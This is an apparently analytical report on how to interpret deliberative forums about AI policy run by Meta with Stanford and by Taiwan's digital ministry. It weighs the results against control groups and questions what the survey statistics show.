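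A separate Colorado control group was sensible because residents may have followed the argument over their state's law more closely than other Americans did. If local news changed opinions in Colorado during the event, a national control group would not have shown the change.

But the Colorado groups were too small to detect most effects. If participants rated proposals from 0 to 10 and individual changes again had a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error would be about 0.55 points for the national comparison and 1.1 points for Colorado. Of the 144 effects that Chang and colleagues measured in 2023, only the effect in Brazil on past conversations was larger than 1.1 points. A lack of significant changes in Colorado would therefore be weak evidence that deliberation had no effect there.

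The lab's event page describes this design but doesn't report whether participants' opinions changed, so the deliberation is more useful here as an example of method than as evidence about what Americans think. *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that Colorado has since narrowed the law, so participants' opinions of the original proposals may not apply to the new version.

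### What a control group cannot separate

Even with a perfect control group, a study measures the effect of the whole event, including the briefing materials, the small groups and the experts. A significant difference shows that something in the event changed opinions, but not that the cause was discussion, which distinguishes a deliberation from a lecture or a leaflet.

Taking part in the forum also exposed people to influences that were not on its agenda. The share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points during the forum, depending on the country, and the new users may have changed their opinions because of that experience. Participants also knew that Meta and Stanford were interested in their answers, which could have led some to give the answers they thought a well-informed person should give.

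Anyone deciding whether to pay for a forum needs to know which part of it changes participants' opinions. If the briefing materials cause most of the change, a company could send them to thousands of people for less than the cost of a weekend of video calls. The choice of experts deserves much more scrutiny if they are the main cause.

Surveying participants more often can help distinguish the effects of learning from those of discussion. South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori poll asked participants whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses surveys from three points in that process: before participants received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day deliberative session. The middle survey separates learning from discussion, at least in time. But answering each additional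 survey may itself change participants' later answers, an effect called panel conditioning, and news can still arrive between surveys. This design therefore needs a control group that answers every survey.

The same paper built AI agents from the records of 498 people's first survey and had them debate the question. The agents didn't reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or the way those opinions later changed. Organizers can't yet save money by replacing a control group with simulated people.

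A stronger design assigns different people to different parts of the package, so that researchers can tell which part has an effect. Margalit and Raviv did this in an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, though not in a deliberation. They randomly varied whether a human or an AI "boss" assigned each person's tasks, and separately varied what the tasks taught people about AI. Working for an AI boss did not change attitudes to AI in public decision-making, but information about the technology did, even when it contradicted people's earlier opinions or their own experience.

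Meta's organizers could have done something similar in 2023 by sending the briefing materials to a random half of the 1,502 controls. Comparing the two halves would have measured the effect of reading, and comparing the readers with the participants would have estimated what the discussions and experts added. The second comparison would still have needed follow-up surveys from people who were invited but did not attend. Taiwan's organizers, who reported no control group, could have begun more simply by sending both surveys to some of the volunteers who did not get a place.

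## What changed in Meta's forums compared with the control groups

The fullest comparison between participants and controls comes from Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries, which makes 144 tests. In 30 of them, the participants' change differed from the control group's by a statistically significant amount.

| Country | Significant before-and-after changes among participants | Significant effects after subtracting controls | Largest effect |
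|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 12 | 7 | −1.148: use past conversations without informing the user |
| Germany | 13 | 8 | +1.009: rely mainly on the user's national organizations for information |
| Spain | 12 | 11 | +0.987: use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them |
| United States | 16 | 4 | −0.595: use past conversations without informing the user |
| Total | 53 | 30 | |

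The before-and-after column includes a few changes that one of Chang and colleagues' tables marks as significant and another does not.

Without control groups, the organizers could have reported 53 significant changes. Only 25 of those remain significant once the control groups' changes are subtracted. Another five effects are significant only because the control groups' ratings fell.

Support for using past conversations without informing the user fell most in the United States, where it dropped by 0.965 points among participants. It also fell by 0.368 points, more than a third as much, among the American controls, who did not deliberate.

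A change that is no longer statistically significant when compared with the control group may still be real, because comparing two groups adds sampling error. If individual changes have a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error is about 0.3 points for the American participants' change and about 0.5 for the difference between participants and the control group. Many real effects of 0.3 or 0.4 points would therefore go undetected.

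### How many effects chance would produce

At the 5% level, 144 tests would produce about seven significant results even if deliberation had no effect on anything. Up to a quarter of the 30 could therefore be false alarms. The stronger results are safer:

| Significance level | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.2 | 30 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 | 4 |

Four results are significant at the 0.1% level. Three are the largest effect in each of Brazil, Germany and Spain. The fourth, also from Spain, is an effect of +0.895 on using past conversations if the user is informed.

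Chance alone would produce about 1.8 significant results per country on average. If the tests were independent, a country with no real effects would still have about a 10% chance of four or more. The American total is therefore weak evidence by itself, especially since answers to similar proposals are correlated.

For one of the 36 items, respondents chose how often a chatbot should tell users that it is a bot, from four answers ranging from "every time" to "unnecessary", instead of giving a 0-to-10 rating. The published averages match those produced by numbering the answers 1 to 4 and counting "don't know" as 5. This item accounts for one significant effect in Spain (+0.193) and one in the United States (+0.204), but neither can be read as a difference on a 0-to-10 scale. Without this item, 28 of 140 effects are significant.

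Twenty-four of those 28 are between 0.43 and 0.73 points in size. The true effects are probably somewhat smaller on average, because a true effect of 0.3 could reach significance only if chance had exaggerated it.

The largest change was in Brazil. Before the forum, participants there were almost evenly divided on whether chatbots should be able to use past conversations without telling the user, with 41.6% in favor and 42.6% opposed. Afterward, 30.2% were in favor and 56.9% opposed. Support fell by about 30 percentage points among those aged 18 to 24, who were roughly a sixth of the participants and so account for about 40% of the overall fall in support.

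### Which effects recur across countries

Chang and colleagues recruited each country's sample separately, so an effect that appears in several countries is less likely to be a fluke. Of the 22 items with at least one significant effect, 16 have one in only one country. The table shows the five rated proposals with significant effects in more than one country, and asterisks mark those effects.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
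|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | −1.148* | −0.46 | −0.491* | −0.595* |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | +0.567* | +0.33 | +0.987* | +0.513* |
| Respond to emotional cues if the user is informed | −0.01 | +0.618* | +0.614* | +0.15 |
| Use international organizations' perspectives, even if they conflict with local ones | −0.548* | −0.09 | +0.491* | −0.25 |
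| Let people use AI in their relationships without telling the other person | −0.729* | +0.451* | +0.27 | −0.27 |

For the two proposals at the top, the effect of deliberation was significant in three countries and in the same direction in all four. If deliberation had no effect, a given proposal would have about a one in 2,000 chance of reaching significance in at least three of the four countries.

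These two results suggest that deliberation strengthened people's preference for control over their own data. But when the proposal said users would be informed and didn't mention deletion, support rose relative to the controls only in Spain, and nearly half of that effect came from support falling among the controls.

Support for the last two proposals in the table rose in some countries and fell in others. Brazilians became less favorable to international perspectives, while Spaniards became more favorable. An average across the four countries would have hidden both changes, so Chang and colleagues are right to treat the forum as four separate deliberations. On some questions, a company can't derive a single global rule for its chatbots from these results.

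Other effects were too small to be significant in most countries but were in the same direction in all of them. Relative to the control groups, support for standardized responses that don't rely on user data rose by 0.509 points in Brazil, 0.39 in Germany, 0.18 in Spain and 0.39 in the United States. Only the Brazilian effect is significant. The average across the four countries is 0.37, with a margin of error of about 0.23 if we use the same standard deviation of three points. Judging effects like this one only by their significance in each country therefore understates the evidence for them.

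### Germany's closing gaps

Five of Germany's eight effects narrowed gaps that already existed before the forum, a pattern that regression to the mean could produce.

Chance gaps also influence which effects reach significance. Suppose deliberation raises the participants' average by 0.3 points, but they started 0.4 points too low by chance. If the chance gap disappears, the measured effect is 0.7 points, which would be significant in Germany even though the true effect of 0.3 points would not be.

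Goyal and colleagues provide a way to estimate how much of a chance gap should disappear. For each question, they measured how strongly a person's first rating predicted a move back toward the average. Completely random answers would score 0.71 on this measure, and the 2023 controls had a median score of 0.526. That score implies that someone who first rated a proposal one point above the average would typically rate it only about half a point above the average the second time. About half of a chance gap should therefore close without any deliberation, which supports extending the earlier half-gap correction to other proposals:

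measured effect + ½ × (participants' starting average − controls' starting average)

| Country and proposal | Starting gap | Measured effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: rely mainly on national organizations | −0.70 | +1.01 | +0.66 |
| Germany: present tradeoffs from the country that created the chatbot | −0.35 | +0.51 | +0.33 |
| Germany: informed users may use chatbots as they like | −1.06 | +0.60 | +0.07 |
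| Germany: secret use of AI in relationships | −0.72 | +0.45 | +0.09 |
| Germany: friendship only, not romance | +0.64 | −0.43 | −0.11 |
| US: cite only peer-reviewed research or major press | −0.55 | +0.55 | +0.27 |
| US: use past conversations if informed and able to delete | −0.51 | +0.51 | +0.26 |
| Brazil: use past conversations without informing the user | −0.67 | −1.15 | −1.48 |
| Brazil: as humanlike as possible without informing the user | −0.57 | −0.52 | −0.81 |

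Three of the five German effects almost vanish. The effect on national organizations shrinks by a third but remains large.

The American effects are also hard to interpret because participants and controls started at different levels, although the gaps were not statistically significant. American participants' support for using past conversations, if users could delete them, rose from 6.98 to 7.50, while the controls' support went from 7.49 to 7.50. The participants may have been persuaded, or their starting average may have been low by chance.

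In Brazil, the two effects in the table widened gaps that were already significant, so the correction makes them larger.

The same contrast appears across all 36 items. The correlation between the starting gap and the measured effect is about −0.3 in Germany and −0.4 in the United States, so gaps there tended to close. It is about +0.2 in Spain and +0.5 in Brazil, where participants tended to move further from the controls.

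The correction assumes that the starting gaps arose by chance. If the Germans who attended really were more cautious than the controls, the gap would have persisted without the forum, and the measured effects would be closer to the truth than the corrected ones. Germany had too many significant gaps for chance to explain them all, so the true effects probably lie between the measured and corrected figures.

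For Germany's other three effects, participants and controls started close together, but 36% to 42% of each effect came from the controls becoming less favorable. The German controls' average ratings fell on 27 of the 36 items between the first and second surveys. If answering the same survey twice makes people less agreeable, participants would have been affected too, and subtracting the controls' decline is correct. If the decline was peculiar to that control group, subtracting it makes every positive German effect look too large.

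The finding on using past conversations without informing the user is the most robust. Participants and controls started only 0.03 points apart in Spain and 0.02 points apart in the United States, and in Brazil the gap widened. The German effect of −0.46 was not significant, but the correction strengthens it to −0.61, close to the Spanish and American effects.

### What averages miss

An average can stay the same while many people change their minds. Goyal and colleagues therefore measured whether people changed places relative to one another, using Kendall's rank correlation. The method takes every possible pair of people and checks whether the person who gave the higher rating in the first survey also gave the higher rating in the second:

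(pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla first rate a proposal 2, 5 and 8. If each then lowers their rating by one point, the average falls, but all three pairs keep their order and the correlation is 1. If they instead answer 5, 2 and 8, the average is still 5, but Ana and Ben have swapped places. Two pairs keep their order and one reverses, so the correlation is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33. Reversing all three pairs would give −1.

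Participants in both forums changed places more than controls did. The last two rows convert the median correlations into shares of pairs.

| | Metaverse forum, 2022 | Chatbot forum, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation, participants | 0.248 | 0.327 |
| Median correlation, controls | 0.296 | 0.385 |
| Questions with a lower correlation among participants | 69 of 71 | 41 of 44 |
| Pairs that reversed order, participants | 37.6% | 33.7% |
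| Pairs that reversed order, controls | 35.2% | 30.8% |

The difference is very consistent across questions but small. Nearly a third of the pairs in the 2023 control group reversed order without deliberation, and deliberation added about three percentage points to that share. Much of the reordering in both groups is probably noise. The shares also include some pairs who gave the same rating in one survey but not in the other, because Goyal and colleagues broke such ties at random.

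They interpret the extra reshuffling as a sign that participants reconsidered their positions instead of all shifting in the same direction. It could also have happened because participants' opinions moved closer together, since small random changes reverse more pairs when people's ratings are close. This might explain part of the 2023 result, when disagreement fell more among participants than among controls. It doesn't fit 2022, when disagreement fell less among participants but they still changed places more than controls did. Participants may also have answered the second survey less carefully after hours of discussion, which would reverse more pairs too.

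#### Controls converged without talking

Goyal and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean rating. Among controls, the variance fell on 69 of 71 questions in 2022, with a median fall of 6.8%, and on 43 of 44 in 2023, with a median fall of 5.8%. Panel conditioning is the most likely explanation.

In 2022, disagreement among forum participants rose on 28 questions and fell on 43, with a median fall of 4.0%, and participants converged less than the control group. In 2023 the median fall was 9.3%, so deliberation seems to have added to the convergence that year.

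These measures matter most for proposals whose averages didn't change. In 2023, 114 of the 144 comparisons of averages showed no significant effect, but some participants may have moved toward a proposal while others moved away from it. The rank correlations suggest that the arguments sometimes had an effect that a company looking only at the averages would miss, though they don't show whether people changed their minds for good reasons.

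### Headline figures without a control group

The best-known result of the 2023 forum is that more participants saw AI as positive afterward. Chang and colleagues report increases of 4.1 percentage points in Brazil, 4.6 in Germany, 8.8 in Spain and 4.6 in the United States. They give these figures only for participants, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the forum. For example, if the share among American controls had risen by three points, the forum's effect there would have been 1.6 points.

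Chang and colleagues don't report the control groups' scores on the knowledge questions. The share of participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or present false information as fact, rose from 39.5% to 60.0% in Germany and from 25.3% to 32.7% in Brazil. The forum is a more convincing explanation here, because the briefing materials contained the answers and the controls never received them. But the controls could have looked up the answers after the first survey.

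Changes in the share of people who support a proposal are also harder to interpret than changes in its average rating, because they include people who had no opinion before. For example, among Americans, support for the proposal that a chatbot with an entertaining personality shouldn't answer questions outside that role rose from 42.7% to 58.3%, but opposition fell only from 22.3% to 19.6%. Most of the new support seems to have come from people without a firm opinion, since the share who answered "don't know" fell from 23.5% to 12.9%.

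Comparison with the control groups shows that deliberation helps people form opinions. According to Goyal and colleagues, "no opinion" answers in the 2023 forum fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants but only from 8.3% to 8.2% among controls, an effect of 3.2 percentage points. In 2022 they fell from 7.3% to 3.3% among participants and from 9.4% to 7.6% among controls, an effect of 2.2 points.

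### The 2024 and 2025 forums

Meta's later forums also had control groups, but their public summaries include much less evidence from those groups. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says the main purpose of the control group in the 2024 forum on AI agents was to show that the event caused the changes in opinion, but its summary doesn't compare participants' changes with the control group's. The research brief from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute also reports only how participants' opinions changed.

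Some of those changes were large. According to a later report by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose by 11.5 percentage points in Nigeria, 11.8 in Turkey, about 12 in India and 8.4 in Saudi Arabia, but only 1.1 in South Africa. Participants also became less likely to agree that people will feel less lonely with AI. In 2023, agreement with a similar statement about chatbots had risen by 5.7 to 10.6 points in Germany, Spain and the United States. The two results don't contradict each other, because the countries and the technology were different. Neither result has a published control comparison.

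The forum's announced findings mostly describe what participants preferred rather than how their views changed. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports support for agents that remember earlier conversations, especially with transparency and user controls, and for agents tailored to a culture or region. Participants may have held these views before the forum. According to the announcement, Meta is supporting independent researchers who will analyze the forum data, so fuller comparisons may follow.

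Drop-out could make such comparisons less reliable. Serban reports that only 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups of the Indian forum, probably part of the 2024 event, completed the second survey. If more people dropped out of one group than the other, the groups may no longer have been comparable.

#### AI glasses

The lab's reports on the 2025 wearables forum are more detailed, but they compare participants with controls only before the event. Every change they report is the difference between participants' answers before and after the event. The table shows the changes of more than one point on the 0-to-10 scale.

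| Country | Proposal | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Workplaces and schools should decide how people use AI glasses there | 6.53 | 7.83 | +1.30 |
| US | No rules for AI glasses at work or school | 3.42 | 2.29 | −1.13 |
| US | No rules for AI glasses in public | 4.24 | 3.20 | −1.04 |
| India | AI glasses should always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 5.67 | 4.40 | −1.27 |
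| India | The AI assistant should decide how people use the glasses in public | 6.19 | 5.07 | −1.12 |

In the 2023 control groups, the largest change on any rated proposal was 0.58 points, about half the size of the changes in the table. News and repeated questioning are therefore unlikely to explain all five results. The comparison is rough, because probably fewer people had firm opinions about AI glasses in 2025 than about chatbots in 2023, and weak opinions are less stable.

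The American results also differ by setting. Participants turned against having no rules in public, at work and at school, but their support for having no rules in private fell by only 0.26 points, which was not significant. A general tendency to give lower ratings the second time would probably have affected all four settings.

Another reason for caution about the results from India is that 50.9% of participants there agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, compared with 20% in the United States, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The lab's report also gives conflicting figures for final support for the proposal that glasses should decide what to capture, with 29.4% in the text and 39.4% in the table. The table must be right because its percentages add up to 100.

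The available findings from the 2025 industry-wide forum on AI agents don't show whether deliberation changed participants' preferences, because they don't include ratings from before and after. According to Meta, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but were more open to these uses with safeguards such as final approval by the user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab adds that participants wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing.

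### Why fewer Americans saw AI as positive in 2025

Before the 2023 forum, 49.8% of American participants thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. Before the 2025 wearables forum, 38.2% did. The share rose to 54.4% after the 2023 forum and 47.2% after the 2025 forum, so the 2025 participants finished below where the 2023 participants had started. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab gives the fall between the two post-forum figures as 9.7 points, but they differ by 7.2 points.

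The figures from before the forums are more useful for tracking public opinion, because deliberation hadn't yet affected them. They differ by 11.6 points. If both groups were simple random samples, the margin of error for this difference would be about seven points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it.

Age, gender and education don't explain it either. The two American samples were almost identical on these traits, using the weighted figures for 2023.

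| Trait | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.4% | 50.9% |
| Aged 55 or over | 37.3% | 38.8% |
| Some college or more | 62.3% | 63.0% |

The remaining explanations are a real change in opinion or a difference in who volunteered. Chatbots were new in October 2023, and an invitation to discuss them may have attracted enthusiasts, while an invitation to discuss glasses that can record other people may have attracted more people who worry about privacy. The two forums may also not have recruited from the same survey panel.

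India's 2025 participants also discussed AI glasses, so their answers partly test whether the topic mainly attracted skeptics. If it did, the share of Indians who saw AI as positive before deliberating should probably have fallen as well, but it rose from 71.3% in 2024 to 77.7% in 2025. This is weak evidence, because the margin of error for the difference would be more than eight points if about a fifth of the 887 participants in 2024 were Indian. The topic could also attract different people in the two countries.

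The American fall may well reflect a real loss of enthusiasm, but the forums can't show how large it was, because each had different participants, all of whom had agreed to take part. The organizers could get a better estimate from the baseline surveys, which also include people who declined the invitation. If YouGov asked everyone in its 2023 American survey about AI's impact, and the organizers asked a similar group the same question in 2025, comparing the answers would largely remove the effect of who volunteered for each forum.

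## What changed in Taiwan, where no control group was reported

Participants in Taiwan's assembly strongly supported regulating AI on large platforms before they deliberated, and their support was slightly lower afterward. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs bases its results on 436 people who completed surveys before and after the deliberation. The surveys covered 17 proposals, and the ministry reports changes in agreement for 15 of them. The share of participants who agreed fell for 14 proposals and rose for one, and the median change was a fall of 4.4 percentage points.

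In the table, subtracting the reported change from the final share gives the "before" figure.

| Proposal | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% | −27.5 |
| Platforms should teach users in their feeds to recognize AI content | 92.0% | 82.7% | −9.3 |
| Platforms should make it easy to report content or appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% | −8.4 |
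| Government should suspend offending AI systems until review | 90.4% | 83.5% | −6.9 |
| Platforms should send corrections to users who saw misinformation | 88.8% | 82.1% | −6.7 |
| Platforms should suspend users who seriously violate standards | 91.8% | 86.9% | −4.9 |
| Government should impose heavy fines on platforms | 89.9% | 85.5% | −4.4 |
| Platforms should detect and label AI content automatically | 92.8% | 88.4% | −4.4 |
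| An independent civic group should oversee fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% | −4.3 |
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility | 88.5% | 85.3% | −3.2 |
| Platforms' AI should rely mainly on internationally accredited information | 86.6% | 83.7% | −2.9 |
| Platforms' AI should use diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% | −2.7 |
| Platforms should make users label AI content | 92.2% | 89.7% | −2.5 |
| Government should bear primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% | −1.0 |
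| Platforms should adopt new technology to detect AI content | about 86% | 89% | +2.6 |

The consensus therefore existed before anyone deliberated. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript of its meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Tang said three demands had "overwhelming support after deliberation": citing sources, suspending users who persistently deceive others, and labeling AI content. The survey proposals closest to these demands ended with 87% to 90% support, but all had started higher.

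The ministry's best-known figure is that 85% of participants wanted platforms to take primary responsibility. But 86.2% wanted the government to take primary responsibility, so at least 71.5% must have agreed with both statements. These answers therefore don't show whether participants preferred self-regulation or government supervision, which was the question in the first subtopic.

### How ratings became percentages

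Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10. The ministry counted ratings of 0 to 4 as disagreement, 5 as neutral and 6 to 10 as agreement. This makes the results easy to read, but a one-point change matters a great deal between 6 and 5 and not at all between 10 and 9. Suppose that 120 of the 436 participants lower their ratings and nobody else changes:

| What the 120 people do | Change in the average rating | Change in agreement |
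|---|---|---|
| Move from 6 to 5 | −0.28 | −27.5 points |
| Move from 10 to 6 | −1.10 | None |
| Move from 10 to 5 | −1.38 | −27.5 points |

The fall in support for disclosing algorithms could thus reflect a large change in opinion or many small ones. Average ratings would help distinguish the two, but the ministry reports them for only one proposal, to add information integrity to the tests at its AI evaluation center. That proposal's average rating rose from 8.14 to 8.19, and 87.9% of participants supported it afterward.

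To test for changes, the ministry used paired t-tests, which compare each person's two ratings:

average change ÷ (standard deviation of the changes ÷ √number of people)

A result above about 2 or below about -2 is statistically significant at the 5% level. If individual changes had a standard deviation of three points, as assumed earlier for Meta's forum, an average would have to change by about 0.28 to be significant. The evaluation center's rise of 0.05, which the ministry describes as a slight increase, is equivalent to 22 people each adding one point. The ministry publishes no p-values, so readers can't tell which of the other changes were significant.

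The percentages allow a rough check. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, compares the people who stopped agreeing with those who started:

(stopped − started) ÷ √(stopped + started)

The ministry doesn't report how many participants started or stopped supporting each position, but the high initial support limits both numbers. Only about 42 participants did not initially support suspending offending AI systems, so at most about 42 could have started to. Support fell by a net 30 people, so at most about 72 stopped. Even in that extreme case, the result is 30 ÷ √114, or 2.8, which is significant. The same calculation for platforms' primary responsibility gives 14 ÷ √114, or 1.3, so that fall could be chance. All five falls of 6.7 points or more are significant even in the extreme case.

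### Why small falls are hard to interpret

Deliberation is only one possible explanation for a significant fall in support. Suppose that one participant in ten was tired after an afternoon online and answered the second survey at random. Five of the 11 possible ratings count as agreement, so about 45% of these people would appear to agree. Support for a proposal would then fall from 90% to 85.5%, roughly the typical fall in Taiwan, without anyone having reconsidered it.

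The high starting levels make such falls more likely. A proposal with 90% support can gain at most ten percentage points, and people who already answered 10 can't express stronger support. New arguments or careless answers therefore have much more room to lower support than to raise it, though the ceiling doesn't lower support by itself.

Fatigue might also explain why support fell most on the last of the four subtopics. Excluding the disclosure of algorithms, support fell by an average of 7.3 points for proposals in that subtopic and 3.4 points for those in the earlier ones. The survey may have asked about them last, when people were paying less attention. They were also the last proposals on the agenda, so participants may have had less time for them, or fresher memories of the arguments against them.

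A control group would have shown how much support fell among people who only answered the questions twice and followed the same news. It would not have shown the effect of tiredness caused by the event itself. Even a control group as large as the assembly, with 436 people, would have left shifts of two to four points ambiguous. If a fifth of the people in each group switched into or out of agreement between surveys, the margin of error for the difference between the groups' changes would be about six points.

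### The fall in support for disclosing algorithms

Random answers cannot plausibly explain the 27.5-point fall, because about 73% of participants would have had to give them. Repeated questioning is also a poor explanation, because the same participants' support for the other proposals typically fell by only about four points between the two surveys. Even if answering twice caused all of that smaller fall, roughly 23 points would remain unexplained.

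Digital practitioners can't account for the whole drop in agreement either. The net loss was about 120 people, but only 104 of the 436 participants did digital work. Even if all of them had switched from agreeing to not agreeing, at least about 16 other participants would have had to switch too.

Deliberation is a likely cause, because the transparency proposal has costs that people may not think of at first. Published algorithms could help fraudsters avoid detection or reveal trade secrets. The briefing materials included arguments for and against each proposal, but the ministry doesn't report which arguments changed people's minds.

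A change in the survey's wording or a misprint could also explain the fall in support. The ministry's report doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, so readers can't check that both surveys used the same wording. If the first asked about "transparency" and the second about a legal duty to disclose algorithms, that change alone could cause a large fall. A control group that answered both surveys would have revealed the effect of a wording change, because its support would have fallen too. The report also misprints the number of men, so the support figure could be a misprint as well.

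### More hope and more worry

Opinions about AI's effects moved much more than most opinions about regulation, and they moved in two directions at once.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive impact on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% | +9.3 |
| AI has a positive impact on my work environment | 59.8% | 71.3% | +11.5 |
| AI has a positive impact on my personal life | 57.6% | 72.2% | +14.6 |
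| AI has a negative impact on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% | +18.8 |
| AI has a negative impact on my work environment | 17.3% | 29.2% | +11.9 |
| AI has a negative impact on my personal life | 16.9% | 28.8% | +11.9 |

These results are compatible, since a person can find AI useful for work and also worry about deepfakes. After the deliberation, the shares of participants who agreed that AI had positive effects on daily life and that it had negative effects added up to 111.4%, so at least 11.4% agreed with both. Before the deliberation, it's possible that no one agreed with both.

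This combination of results also rules out some simple explanations. If participants had started agreeing more with everything, support for the proposals should have risen as well. If a tenth of them had answered at random, belief in negative effects on daily life would have risen by only about three points, and belief in positive effects would have fallen by about two.

The event's content is a better explanation for these changes. Before the discussions, participants watched two videos, each about four and a half minutes long, on AI's benefits, its use in realistic fakes, and its potential to help people check information. Someone who had given AI little thought could easily come away with more hopes and more fears. Still, the first survey may have prompted people to notice AI in their own lives, and the ministry doesn't report how long before the event they took it. A control group would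 have measured that effect, and the changes are large enough to make the comparison informative.

The share of participants who considered their opinion important in their community also rose, by 17.3 points to 60.8%, and the share who considered it important on social media rose by 12.0 points to 55.9%. Being listened to for an afternoon might have caused these increases, since answering two surveys seems unlikely to have done so alone. But the ministry surveyed participants immediately after the event, so the increases may have been brief.

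### Trust in the ministry

The share of participants who trusted the ministry rose from 59.0% to 68.2%. The ministry hosted the event, and the text message invitation preserved on Cofacts named the ministry. Participants who had enjoyed the event may have rated the ministry more favorably out of politeness.

However, trust in scholars and experts rose by a similar amount, from 61.4% to 71.2%, as did trust in people in the community, from 40.2% to 48.4%. Politeness toward the ministry alone would not explain these increases. But all three groups took part in the event, with scholars answering questions and ordinary people joining the discussions. Participants might have had good reasons to trust each group more, or they might have felt more generous toward everyone because they enjoyed the afternoon.

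Asking participants how much they trusted an institution with no role in the event, such as the courts, could have separated these possibilities with less effort than a control group. If trust in the courts had also risen by nine points, the ministry's gain would be little evidence of a change specific to the ministry. A control group would have shown whether news or repeated questioning raised trust, but not whether participants were being polite, since only they had been the ministry's guests.

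*Rebuilding Trust?*, by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, describes earlier findings on deliberation and trust as mixed, so research elsewhere gives no strong reason to expect an increase in trust. The paper uses difference-in-differences, a method Taiwan's data do not allow, to study whether Meta's chatbot forum changed trust in other people and in the sponsor.

### What participants learned

The average knowledge score rose from 3.48 to 3.97 correct answers. The ministry's report doesn't give the number of questions, so it is unclear whether participants knew most of the answers or few of them.

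Some of the gain may come from guessing. The ministry gave no points for a wrong answer or "don't know", so guessing could only help. If each question had four options, someone who replaced two "don't know" answers with blind guesses would gain half a point on average. People could also have looked up the answers after the first survey. Real learning is plausible, since participants had a handbook and access to experts, and in Norway's experiment self-reported knowledge of AI rose only in the group that discussed AI. But attributing a rise this small to learning would require a comparison with people who took the same quiz twice without joining the assembly.

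Participants thought they had learned a good deal about AI, giving the statement that their knowledge had increased an average rating of 7.56 out of 10. They gave a lower rating, 6.22, to the statement that their attitudes had changed. They rated the handbook and the expert session at 8.00 and the small-group discussions at 7.01. The ministry also reports a rating of 9.52 for understanding the challenges of AI development, which may be another misprint. More than half of participants would have had to answer 10 to produce that average, and no other rating in the evaluation exceeds 8.50.

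### Whether attitudes became more cautious

The ministry concludes that attitudes toward the proposals "tended to be cautious rather than extreme after deliberation". If this means that people became less willing to endorse proposals, the 14 declines in support are evidence for it. But people didn't become especially wary of harsh measures. Support for teaching users to recognize AI content and for an easy way to report posts fell about twice as much as support for heavy fines.

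If the ministry means that fewer people gave extreme ratings, its percentages can't show this, because ratings of 6 and 10 both count as support. A move from 10 to 7 would leave the percentages unchanged, and a move from 6 to the more extreme 0 would appear only as a loss of support. The ministry could test its conclusion by publishing how many people chose each rating, or the variance, before and after deliberation. Even then, a narrower spread of opinion in Taiwan would not by itself show that discussion had moderated anyone, because the control groups in Meta's forums converged without deliberating.

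### The missing detailed report

No fuller account of the results appears to be public. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the event but gives no results and refers readers to the ministry. Liu's entry on Participedia repeats the main findings. Gelauff and colleagues cite only the ministry's report for this assembly in their catalog of events on the Stanford platform, though the catalog doesn't aim to list every publication. They cite a journal article by Fan and Siu (2025) for a 2022 Taiwanese poll on climate and energy, so a similar article on the AI assembly may yet appear. None of these sources mentions a control group for the Taiwanese assembly.

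Separate results for digital practitioners are also missing, which matters most for the small changes. Support for platforms having primary responsibility fell by 3.2 points, or about 14 people, so the fall could have come entirely from practitioners while the general public's opinion stayed the same.

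## Judging whether the participants speak for the public

When a sponsor announces what "the public" wants after a deliberation, the announcement can contain up to three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The participants look like the public | Population figures for age, sex, education and similar traits |
| They thought like the public before the event | Answers to the same questions from people who did not volunteer |
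| Their later views are what the public would think after deliberating | All of the above, a control group, and signs that deliberation affects volunteers and other people alike |

Fishkin says the starting group should be "as representative as possible in both demographics and attitudes", as quoted in Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025).

The last claim is the hardest to support, because nobody can make a whole country deliberate and compare the results. For an average rating, the error is:

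(participants' starting average − public's starting average) + (effect on participants − effect on the public, if it deliberated)

Suppose participants initially rate a proposal 0.5 points higher than the public does, and the forum lowers their ratings by 0.3 points. If it would have lowered everyone else's by 0.6, the participants end up 0.8 points above the rating the public would have given after deliberating. That gap would remain even if a control group measured the forum's effect on participants perfectly. A good survey can measure the difference in starting averages, but researchers can only estimate the difference in effects, for instance by checking whether the most reluctant recruits changed their minds in the same way as the keenest ones.

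### Testing Stanford's claim about the 2023 forum

Chang and colleagues call the 2023 results "generalizable to the general population" of each country. They justify this in their key findings by saying that the participants were highly representative, and in their account of the weighting by saying that the results are weighted. Both reasons concern demographics, so they support only the claim that the participants resembled the public in those traits.

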